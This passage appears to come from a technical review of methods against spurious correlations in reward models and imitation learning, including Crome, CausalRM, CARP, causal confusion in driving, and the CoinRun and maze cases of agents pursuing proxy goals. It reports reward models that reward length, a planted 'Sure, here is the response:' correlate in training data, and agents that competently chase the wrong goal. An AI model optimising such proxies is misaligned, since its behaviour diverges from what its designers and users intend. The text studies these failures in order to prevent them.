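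An edit for clarity may also change an answer's length, so a reward model trained only on these pairs could still learn to reward length. Crome therefore adds pairs labelled as ties, which it makes by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. If two answers about baking bread appear under a question about tax, neither is useful, and a reward model that prefers the longer one is responding to an irrelevant feature. Crome can make these pairs without a list of irrelevant features.

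For a tie, with Δ the difference between the two scores and σ the function that turns a difference into a probability of winning, the training penalty is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This loss is smallest, about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. Before training, Crome discards the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and confidently.

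Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to weaken irrelevant cues. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. These are the results for models built on Gemma-2-9B that judge two answers side by side:

| RewardBench category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
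| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Harder chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

When the models scored each answer separately, Crome's average lead over RRM shrank to 2 points, and Crome did worse than RRM on harder chat (65.8% against 69.2%). On reWordBench, which alters the text in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code, the side-by-side version of Crome beat the baselines on 21 of 23 alterations.

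Better rankings also led to better choices of answers. Srivastava and colleagues had a language model write 32 answers to each question, then used each reward model to select the highest-scoring one. GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's better in 21.9%, with the rest tied.

The tie pairs contributed to these gains, since every version of Crome that included some kind of tie beat the version without any. But a tie between two answers paired with an unrelated question shows only that length should not matter when both answers are useless. A reward model could learn to score all off-topic answers equally and still favour length among relevant ones. Crome's theoretical guarantee does not rule this out, because it assumes perfect edits and that irrelevant features are never effects of relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues themselves give clarity and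 length as an example of features that change together.

### Separating causes inside the reward model

Two methods from 2026 build the distinction between causes and correlates into the reward model's training without editing the answers in the training pairs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM. It splits a language model's embedding of a question and answer, the list of numbers that represents them, into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. A penalty keeps the causal part compact. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the split to make it fail. A third component rebuilds the original embedding from both parts, which discourages the method from throwing information away.

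On math problems like those it was trained on, CausalRM picked the preferred answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for a standard reward model and 68.3% for the best alternative. On problems from other collections, it picked the preferred answer 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the standard model. The difference was larger for language models trained with these rewards. On the first kind of problem, 74.0% of final answers were correct with CausalRM and 67.8% with the standard reward model.

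This procedure doesn't set any feature from outside, though, so it has to rely on the labels alone to separate causes from correlates. If the porch records were the training data, the light would predict the reward perfectly. The procedure removes whatever predicts reward from the non-causal part, so it would remove the light from that part. The compactness penalty might then keep either the light or the parcel in the causal part, and nothing would favor the one that causes the reward.

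In one test, Yang and colleagues planted a correlate by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. They then added it to 30% of all answers in the test data. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on the familiar kind of dialogue was 1.7 points lower for CausalRM and 11.4 points lower for the standard model. InfoRM, which compresses the embedding but does not split it, lost 4.0 points, so compression may account for much of the protection. The phrase was also an imperfect correlate. If the insertions were independent, about a third of the training pairs had it in both answers or neither, and the models needed other features to tell those answers apart.

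Their evidence on length is weaker. CausalRM's average score barely varied between short and long solutions, but this compares different solutions to different problems, the kind of comparison Reber and colleagues warn against.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a good answer should reveal what the question was. Its method, CARP, trains a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the question from the answer. The decoder trains on four answers to each of 20,000 questions. The four answers mostly share the question's intent but vary in length and tone, so the decoder learns to disregard style. CARP then adds the decoder's reconstruction error as an extra term in the reward model's training, and the resulting model gives higher scores to answers that fit the question.

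The decoder scored an original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It ranked people's preferred answers above their rejected ones only 48.7% of the time, about chance, so it measures something different from human preference. On RewardBench, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with CARP scored 86.8%, compared with 83.2% for one trained the ordinary way and 85.9% for RRM.

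Lu and colleagues also used the double rewrite to test their result. They lengthened 100 helpful answers, then shortened the lengthened versions, and had each reward model compare the two. The ordinary model favoured one length in about three-quarters of the pairs, while the CARP model favoured each length about equally often. When the longer version also went off-topic, the CARP model preferred the on-topic version 64% of the time and the ordinary model half the time.

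CARP's assumption fails when the right response doesn't give what the question asks for. For example, a refusal to explain how to make a weapon fits the request badly. On safety questions, the 9-billion-parameter CARP model scored slightly below the ordinary one (88.2% against 89.7%), even though Lu and colleagues switched off the extra term in extreme cases. They also acknowledge that CARP can favour answers that are on-topic but false.

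### Who decides what is causal

These methods use the word "causal" for different things, and different parties settle what it covers.

| Method | What happens to the reward model | Who or what picks the causal attributes |
|---|---|---|
| RATE, Reber and colleagues | It stays as it is, and the method measures its scores | The experimenter names an attribute, and the scores show whether it has an effect |
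| Crome, Srivastava and colleagues | It trains on edited pairs and ties | A language model lists the qualities that should matter |
| CausalRM, Yang and colleagues | It trains with a split embedding | Human preference labels, together with the training penalties |
| CARP, Lu and colleagues | It trains with an extra term | The designers, who assume that fit with the question is what matters |

Only *RATE* discovers a causal effect by intervening, and that effect is on the score. The other papers assume what should affect the score and try to make the reward model conform to that assumption.

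### The rewriter's own correlations

One objection to using a language model to change a single feature of an answer is that it may change others too. The model learned to write from text in which helpful answers tend to be long, well formatted and confident, so when asked for a more helpful answer, it is likely to write one that is also longer, better formatted and more confident. Its answers would then preserve the correlation that the experimenter wanted to break.

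The double rewrite answers part of this objection, because habits that show up in every rewrite cancel, as the test with misspelled reviews shows. Crome has some of the same protection, although Srivastava and colleagues do not make this argument. The language model's rewrite wins the pair when it improves an answer and loses when it makes the answer worse. A habit that appears in all the model's writing therefore appears on both the winning and the losing side, and if the two kinds of pair are about equally common, the habit does not predict which answer wins.

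Neither method removes unintended changes that depend on the direction of the edit. If improved answers always gain headings and spoiled ones always lose them, the edited pairs favor answers with headings. Crome's ties help counteract this, within the limits described above. A newer rewriter than GPT-4o would probably make fewer stray edits, but it still could not lengthen an answer without adding something.

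The choice of rewriter affects the results. Srivastava and colleagues normally used Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the qualities and edit the answers, but they repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B. Crome's average on RewardBench fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, and its lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the stronger model's knowledge. That seems fair, though about half of the lead depended on using the stronger model.

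Agreement between two rewriters would provide limited reassurance, because language models learn from much of the same text and may share habits. Edits by people are a more independent check. Reber and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark for which people rewrote restaurant reviews to change one aspect at a time, such as whether the reviewer liked the ambience. Scoring a few hundred answers edited by hand in this way alongside a language model's versions would show which attributes the model tends to change together.

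## Asking an expert about altered situations

The rewriting methods alter a text and check whether its score changes. An experimenter can similarly alter the situation a person faces and check whether she decides differently. This idea comes from imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert.

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The images show the road and a dashboard with a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, but for one network the dashboard is masked. Both networks copy the recorded driver closely, but only the one trained with the dashboard masked drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake only when the light is on, and since the light comes on only after braking, it fails to brake for pedestrians.

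De Haan and colleagues treat worse performance with more information as a symptom of causal confusion, because extra information normally helps a learner. They cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert's recorded actions better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far (145 versus 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4).

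### What the recordings leave out

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 10% of the recorded moments, and the driver brakes in exactly those moments. In the recordings she always brakes when the light is on and never when it is off. Now suppose a mechanic wires the light to a separate switch and flips it at random. She would brake 10% of the time whether the light was on or off, so the light does not cause her to brake.

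*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) defines the target of imitation as what the expert would do under do(state = s). If hidden circumstances also affect her, the target is the action she would choose most often across them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that recordings generally don't determine the expert's policy without further assumptions. It makes the problem solvable by assuming, among other things, that the hidden influence is added to her action.

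Statistical tests for causes can also fail on recordings. De Haan and colleagues tried one on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. The learner saw two features that the expert used and one that she didn't, her own previous action. On their own, the two causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about her next action, and the irrelevant feature carried 0.65. The test measures how much of this information remains once the previous state and action are known. Almost none remained for any of the three (0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 bits), because the previous state and action largely determine the current features. The test would therefore have ruled out both real causes along with the irrelevant feature.

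### One policy for every set of possible causes

If the learner observes n features, each may or may not influence the expert, which gives 2^n possible sets of causes. Fourteen features give 16,384 sets. De Haan and colleagues avoid training a separate network for each one:

1. Write a candidate set as a list G of n ones and zeros, with a one for each feature in the set.
2. For each training example, draw G at random and replace the features outside the set with zeros.
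3. Give the network the remaining features together with G, so that it can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero.
4. Train the network to reproduce the expert's action.

The finished network contains a policy for every candidate set, and specifying G selects one of them. Many of these policies fit the recordings equally well. The next step is to find out which set is right, either by asking the expert or by trying the policies out.

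To ask the expert, the method runs a mixture of the policies and collects the states they reach. It gives each state X a disagreement score,

D(X) = average over G of KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X)),

where π_G is the policy for set G, π_mix is the average of all the policies, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The expert then says what she would do in the states with the highest scores, and the method looks for the set whose policy best matches her answers.

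Suppose there are two candidate policies, one that brakes for pedestrians and one that brakes for the light. With a pedestrian ahead and the light on, both brake, so their disagreement is zero and the expert's answer wouldn't help distinguish them. With an empty road and the light on, only the light-based policy brakes. The average policy is then split evenly between braking and not braking, and each candidate differs from it by log 2, or about 0.69. If the expert says she wouldn't brake here, the light-based policy is wrong.

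When nobody can ask the expert, or asking would endanger a human driver, the method runs a candidate policy for a whole episode and uses the total reward, called the return, as the score for that policy's set. This doesn't require knowing which moments earned the reward.

Either way, scoring all 2^n sets would take too long, so de Haan and colleagues assume that each feature adds a fixed amount to the score:

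score(G) ≈ w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ + b.

The method tries some sets of features, fits the weights by linear regression, tries more sets that score well under those weights, and repeats. It finally keeps the features with positive weights. Suppose a policy gets a reward of 10 if its input includes only the pedestrian, and 0 if it includes only the light, both or neither. The fit gives the pedestrian a weight of +5 and the light −5, so the method correctly keeps only the pedestrian.

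The assumption can fail when features interact. Suppose a policy using either one of two sensors earns 10, a policy using both earns 4, and a policy using neither earns 0. Both sensors get a weight of +2, so the method keeps both, although using only one would earn more.

### What the experiments found

De Haan and colleagues added a correlate to five simulated tasks by showing the learner the previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot, the previous action appeared as an extra number among the features. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, it appeared as a symbol on the screen. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, so they could answer any number of questions.

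On MountainCar and Hopper, running candidate policies for tens of episodes identified the true causes and brought performance close to that of a learner without the planted feature. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an agent until its behaviour resembles the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper.

Querying the expert also identified the true causes on these two tasks, but recovered only part of the lost performance. It took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert to label the states the learner reaches and retrains on those labels. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to earn similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. GAIL, with its 1,500 episodes, did better on Hopper than querying the expert.

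For the Atari games, another network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Running policies then removed the harm from the planted symbol on Pong and UpNDown and reduced it on Enduro. Expert queries didn't work on these games. De Haan and colleagues believe this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for earning reward. For example, a Pong policy could match the expert in nearly every frame and still miss the ball.

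The method also works best when the features are separate, as with cholesterol and its two components. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar features by a random rotation, the return worsened from −137 to −145 with 30 episodes of running policies, and from −140 to −165 with 20 expert queries.

These expert queries are about states the learner reaches by driving, so nobody sets the brake light directly. A learner that brakes for no reason turns on the light on an empty road, which breaks the correlation in the recordings. But braking also slows the car, so covering the light would be a cleaner intervention than one that changes both features.

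### Causes of an action and causes of reward

Expert queries identify what causes the expert to act, which isn't always what causes reward. Suppose deliveries earn double on Sundays. The day is a cause of reward, but a courier who delivers every parcel as well as she can behaves the same way all week, so questions about her actions wouldn't reveal that the day matters. Running candidate policies probably wouldn't reveal it either, because a policy that takes the day as an input earns no more than one that doesn't.

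A habit can cause the opposite error, for example if the courier always waits for the porch light because her first employer insisted on it. Neither error matters much for a program that only has to do the job as well as she does, since the unnecessary wait wastes little time and the Sunday bonus wouldn't change what the program does.

### Making new situations and choosing recorded ones

A query can present a situation that the records lack, such as an unlit porch with a parcel, which requires an intervention. It can also select recorded cases for someone to label or for a program to study more closely. Both are often called "active learning", but selection cannot help if every recorded case follows the correlation.

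Suppose a share α of the records are exceptions, in which the correlation fails, and training draws each exception k times as often as an ordinary record. Exceptions then make up

kα / (kα + 1 − α)

of what the learner sees. If α is 2%, setting k to 49 raises their share to half. If α is zero, their share stays at zero for every k.

*Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) shows how much selecting training records can help when some of them are exceptions to a misleading correlation. The agents learned from fixed records of actions and rewards. Several networks estimated the value of each action, and the agents trained more often on records where the networks disagreed. Another version favoured records with large prediction errors.

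In one task, an agent drove towards a traffic light, and a tile in the corner of the screen flashed yellow whenever the vehicle ahead had stopped. Obeying the tile was the right policy for 98% of the data. With random sampling, the agent took four times as many training steps to reach a good policy as one that never saw the tile. With active sampling, it learned about as fast as it would have without the tile.

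In a maze task, the goal was in the top-right corner in 6,000 recorded episodes and at a random location in another 200. Active sampling matched the best result of ordinary sampling in half the training steps, but the final scores were similar. In Enduro with the previous action shown on screen, active sampling raised the final score by about 40%. Active sampling from 70% of the Enduro records beat ordinary sampling from all of them, which suggests that more records with the same imbalance would have been a poor substitute for active sampling.

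How well this works depends on how reliably the networks' uncertainty reflects what they haven't learned. Gupta and colleagues found that an agent learned faster from records chosen by ten networks than from records chosen by three. If all the networks confidently relied on the tile, uncertainty would not lead them back to the exceptions.

### When choosing comparisons is not enough

Tien and colleagues' reward models failed despite training on 52,326 comparisons. Those comparisons came from only 324 runs of the robot, each paired with every other (324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326). Few if any runs showed the spoon behind the patient's head, and choosing different pairs from the same runs could not have added more examples of it.

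More runs helped on the feeding task, where the share of successful attempts rose from 6% with 40 runs to 44% with 120 and 60% with 324. On a task in which the robot had to scratch an itch, the share never exceeded 1.3%.

Tien and colleagues also tried adding new runs. They trained a policy on the learned reward, compared ten of its runs with each other and with the old runs, and trained further. They repeated this 50 times. The reward model's error on test comparisons stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly, so new situations are not enough by themselves. I suspect this is partly because nobody designed the runs to separate particular features, as an experimenter would by switching off a light and leaving the parcel where it was. The short rounds of extra training may also have contributed.

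Chen and colleagues tested selection on Confusing Minigrid, their set of six small navigation tasks. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there has calm water only at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water. The records include runs by a nearly random policy, which can stop anywhere, so they can contain examples of calm water away from the goal. In the other three tasks, the misleading feature is the goal's usual position or colour.

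The IMPEC method ranks runs from best to worst. It picks the run whose place in the ranking should give the reward model the most information, and a person compares that run with a few already ranked until its place is clear. IMPEC then derives the remaining comparisons without asking the person, because if run A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. The table compares the average true reward over five training runs for IMPEC and for two standard methods that choose comparisons one pair at a time.

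| Task | Random comparisons | Information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC | p-value for IMPEC against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 7.33 | 14.66 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 4.06 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 9.75 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.51 | 3.60 | 4.66 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 9.93 | 10.80 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
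| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

IMPEC scored highest on five of the six tasks, but the evidence is weak. Only one p-value is below 0.05, and correcting it for six tests would raise it to about 0.06. In a larger comparison with 25 training runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and random comparisons failed six times (p = 0.08). The standard active methods were often no better than random, and choosing pairs by information gain did worse than random on four tasks.

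IMPEC used 300 comparisons on the simpler tasks. Standard training, which chooses comparisons at random, still failed in some runs with 900 but became as consistent as IMPEC with 1,500. One would expect this if the records contain a few exceptions that random selection eventually includes.

### Making pairs and then choosing among them

Selection is also useful after an intervention. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study language models that learn from preferences. More comparisons of the same kind would keep the misleading correlation, so the researchers pair a preferred answer with a copy that differs only in irrelevant features. Each pair counts as a tie, as in Crome.

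The model learns more from a tie when it scores the two answers further apart. The strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the two scores. This is 0 if the model already scores the answers equally, 0.24 if m is 0.5, and 0.96 if m is 4. Moya and colleagues therefore pick the ties whose answers the current model scores furthest apart.

In one test, a language model recommended hotels. Features such as the building's age correlated with quality in training, but the correlation was reversed in the test. The model picked the better hotel 74.6% of the time with 500 ties chosen at random, and 92.1% of the time with 500 chosen by score difference. In another test, where the preferred answers in training usually contained more emojis, choosing ties by score difference instead of at random raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%.

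Moya and colleagues knew which features were irrelevant because they had built the tasks. They did not ask a person whether these pairs were really ties, and they leave open how to make reliable ties from ordinary preference data. An expert could help by checking the few pairs the method selects.

### Questions aimed at neglected features

The expert's attention is another source of ambiguity. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone showing a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so her distance from the laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it.

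In their model, the probability of a demonstrated movement τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ measures feature i, θᵢ is how much she cares about it and βᵢ is how much attention she pays to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ. An important feature with little attention (θ = 10, β = 0.1) looks exactly like a minor one with full attention (θ = 1, β = 1).

The robot looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the expert were controlling them. It then tells the expert that it is uncertain about a feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. Merker and colleagues describe this as a causal intervention, one that changes the expert's attention but leaves the kitchen unchanged. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered the reward better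 than undirected ones.

This way of finding gaps would probably miss the porch light. The light is on in every recorded delivery, so it varies no more than if the courier had carefully kept it on. Merker and colleagues compare the variation with simulations in which the expert does or doesn't care about a feature, but this helps only if the light is off in some of the simulated deliveries.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps its weight estimates for features that the expert demonstrated well, discards its estimates for neglected features, and assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights near zero. It then asks the expert to compare the two movements that should reduce its uncertainty most. Since most of the uncertainty is about neglected features, the two movements tend to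 differ in those.

In simulated tasks, this raised the reward after five questions by an average of 13%, and by up to 31%, compared with standard active learning. The robot chose its questions from a large bank of randomly varied simulated movements, which was likely to include cases that separate the features. The method is weaker at identifying irrelevant features, because it relies on the language model to do so. If the model wrongly labelled a real cause of reward as irrelevant, the robot would start by treating it that way and would be unlikely to ask about it.

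Merker and colleagues also told people which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 participants, the revised starting estimates and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. Participants found the questions easier with explanations. But the researchers had told participants what to value and had given the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify those features itself.

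Focusing on one feature also left one participant unsure how much to prioritise it over the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of the explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

### How far to trust the answers

Random mistakes in the expert's answers are the easiest to correct, by asking the same question more than once. If she errs 10% of the time and her mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Repeating the question doesn't help if she misunderstands the situation in the same way each time.

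Even rare labelling mistakes can do a lot of damage. Tien and colleagues simulated a person whose choices were slightly random and who, in one experiment, mislabelled fewer than 3% of comparisons. The reward models still scored well on test comparisons, but policies trained on them did much worse. Methods that derive new comparisons from old ones can also multiply an error. Suppose a person is placing the best run so far into a ranking of 29 and wrongly judges it worse than the middle one. Even if all her later answers are correct, the run ends up below 15 worse runs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to such noise, and they tested it with little noise.

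Experts also make errors when asked about unfamiliar situations. A driver knows what she would do if the brake light were covered, but has less idea what she would do in a car that had been braking at random for a minute, as an untrained learner's car might. The same may be true of the trained programs that served as experts on the Atari games, though de Haan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

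An expert may also be unable to say what she responded to. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* points out that a choice between two answers doesn't reveal the reason for it, and suggests collecting reasons as well. Hwang and colleagues do this with ReCouPLe, which uses a person's stated reason to separate the relevant part of the reward from the rest. Unlike the standard model, it kept improving as the number of comparisons rose. But it depends on people giving their real reasons, and a driver who had come to rely on the brake light of the car ahead might sincerely say she was watching the road.

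Expert queries like those of de Haan and colleagues avoid this problem because the expert only has to say what she would do. Showing her the altered scene and recording her response is even better, because people can also be wrong about what they would do.

People have similar trouble explaining why a robot failed. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that crashes while fetching a glass mug because it has only handled ceramic and metal ones. Its owner might wrongly blame the coffee table. In the paper's method, she demonstrates the task once, and an algorithm searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot act as she did. If changing the mug to ceramic is enough, she sees both versions and says whether the material should matter. If she says it shouldn't, the robot trains on copies of her demonstration with mugs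 of other materials.

The intervention shows which features the robot responds to, and the owner only has to say whether it should respond to them. In tests, seeing the altered versions helped human users identify irrelevant features more accurately. The method still needs a list of features that might matter and a program that can change each of them in an image, so it can't cover features missing from the list.

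## Varying the training environment

A designer who trains an agent in a simulator can put it in altered situations directly, without asking an expert. The standard method is domain randomisation, in which she lists the factors that might vary, such as the light and the weather, and the simulator draws a new value for each in every episode. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used this method to train a vision system entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. They reasoned that if the simulator was varied enough, the real world would look to the system like another variation. The system located real objects to within 1.5 cm.

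*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) interprets these random draws as causal interventions. The draws work like the separate coin flips for the parcel and the light, which stop the light from predicting the reward if the reward depends only on the parcel.

Mozifian and colleagues show that the causes of reward can be identified from the data if training includes an intervention on every feature and the reward is a linear function of the features with Gaussian noise. The values don't have to be realistic, so a table can have textures the robot will never meet, as long as the texture varies. But the interventions must not change the reward or how the environment works. If a robot has to reach a red target, a random colour shift could turn the target green, and the image would no longer match the reward.

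### A coin that was always on the right

The best-known failure of this kind involves CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, and the only reward comes from collecting a coin at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that were trained on such levels and then tested on levels with the coin placed at random. They avoided the obstacles competently but ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

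The training levels had varied layouts and obstacles, but none of that variety separated the coin from the end of the level.

The failure is easy to underestimate because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 standard levels collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

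Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and more randomisation improved it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level could cope with coins anywhere. But in a maze experiment in the earlier paper, where the cheese was placed in a region around the upper right corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

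When two features both match the reward in training, it is hard to predict which one an agent will follow. One agent in the earlier paper learned to seek a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained agents in over 100 different ways to seek coloured shapes in mazes, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

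They also found that agents trained on one goal and then another often still valued features of the first. If agents also keep valuing correlates of reward, a designer should vary the environment from the start, because variation added later may not undo what the agent has learned.

### When the informative situations are rare

A designer may not know which situations to add, and random sampling may rarely produce them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this case, calling each setting of the environment a level. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than some amount C. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so training on it can never discourage pursuing the proxy.

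Their first theorem, described earlier, shows that when total reward ranges from 0 to 1, ordinary training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere if the share α of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerated shortfall ε. It also shows that if distinguishing levels make up a share β in deployment, some such policy loses more than βC there.

When α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the proxy policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is within the 0.02 allowed. In deployment it loses more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

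The second theorem concerns a different training objective, minimax regret, which is to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over every possible mixture of levels. According to the theorem, any policy within ε of this minimum also comes within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever α and β are.

A policy that can observe which level it is in could act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. An accepted policy therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the deployment mixture. With the numbers above, the proxy policy has a worst-case regret of more than 0.8, far above the 0.02 allowed.

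The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot tell some levels apart. Suppose two houses look identical, but one household wants parcels on the mat and the other wants them behind the gate. No policy can then have a worst-case regret below 0.5. Reducing a regret of 0.5 at a third house would not improve the worst case, so training may leave it there, even if the agent could see exactly what to do at that house. In deployment at the third house, the theorem would allow a loss of up to 0.5 + ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement that keeps reducing regret on the other levels once the worst case can't be improved.

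### Finding them without knowing the proxy

Minimax-regret training uses an adversary, a program that chooses levels in which the agent's regret is high. Suppose the robot has learned to deliver only to lit porches. On a lit porch it earns 1 and the best possible reward is 1, so its regret is 0. On a dark porch it earns 0 but could have earned 1, so its regret is 1. The adversary therefore chooses more dark porches, even if no one has identified the light as a proxy, and the robot can improve only by delivering to them.

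*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that domain randomisation is the special case in which every level is equally worth choosing. An adversary that chose the levels with the lowest reward could keep choosing a porch behind a locked gate, where every policy earns nothing and the robot has nothing to learn. A regret-seeking adversary would not choose this level, because the regret there is zero.

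Regret is hard to calculate because it depends on the best possible reward, which is usually unknown. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) estimates regret by running a second agent in the same level and subtracting the first agent's average reward from the second agent's best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead subtract the agent's current average reward from the highest reward it has ever earned in that level. For comparison, they also calculate the best possible reward exactly with a graph algorithm, which is feasible only because their levels are small mazes.

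One of the two adversaries tested, PLR⊥, samples levels from the ordinary training distribution, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The other, ACCEL, does the same but also randomly edits stored levels, so it can produce many variants of a level in which the agent did badly.

### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. They then tested it on levels that were almost all distinguishing.

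| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that plain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained with plain randomisation skilfully pursued the proxy. The adversarial methods generally worked with rarer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked at 1%, and some well below that. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

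ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain randomisation in Keys and Chests. An ordinary level there has 3 keys and 10 chests. A distinguishing level has 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that overvalues keys wastes time gathering more than it can use. Because chests are scarce in distinguishing levels, the mouse rarely gets a high reward by chance, and the estimate of the best possible reward is too low. For example, if the mouse could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and now opens one on average, its estimated regret is zero. The adversary then doesn't select the levels that the mouse most needs to train on.

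These thresholds aren't general rules, since 2% was enough in CoinRun. They depend on how easy the proxy is to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately made it easy by showing the dish in six identical input channels and the cheese in one. Training with plain randomisation for much longer in that maze made the agent only slightly more robust.

Better estimates of regret would help. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and propose one that identifies them better. They also give the level generator more frequent feedback as it builds a level. The combination consistently beat existing methods, especially in larger environments, but it is unknown whether it would have solved Keys and Chests.

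*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* avoids estimating regret by favouring levels that the agent solves only some of the time. This could backfire with a strong proxy, because the method would be unlikely to choose dark porches for a robot that always fails on them.

### What the designer has to get right

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward in distinguishing levels is reliable. This assumption matters more with an adversary, because the adversary looks for levels where the agent could earn more. If a level contains a printed photograph of a parcel that would fool the doorbell camera, a robot that ignores the photograph and finds no parcel to deliver has high regret. The adversary would choose such levels often, which would train the robot to use the photograph.

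They also assume that the designer can build distinguishing levels. The second theorem covers only deployment conditions that the simulator can produce, so it does not cover changes in a correlate that nobody thought to vary. Suppose the designer randomises the light, the weather and the time of day, but every parcel in her simulator is a brown box. "Parcel on the mat" and "brown object on the mat" then agree in every level, and the robot may learn to deliver brown objects. The share of distinguishing levels for that proxy is zero, and an adversary restricted to her simulator cannot raise it.

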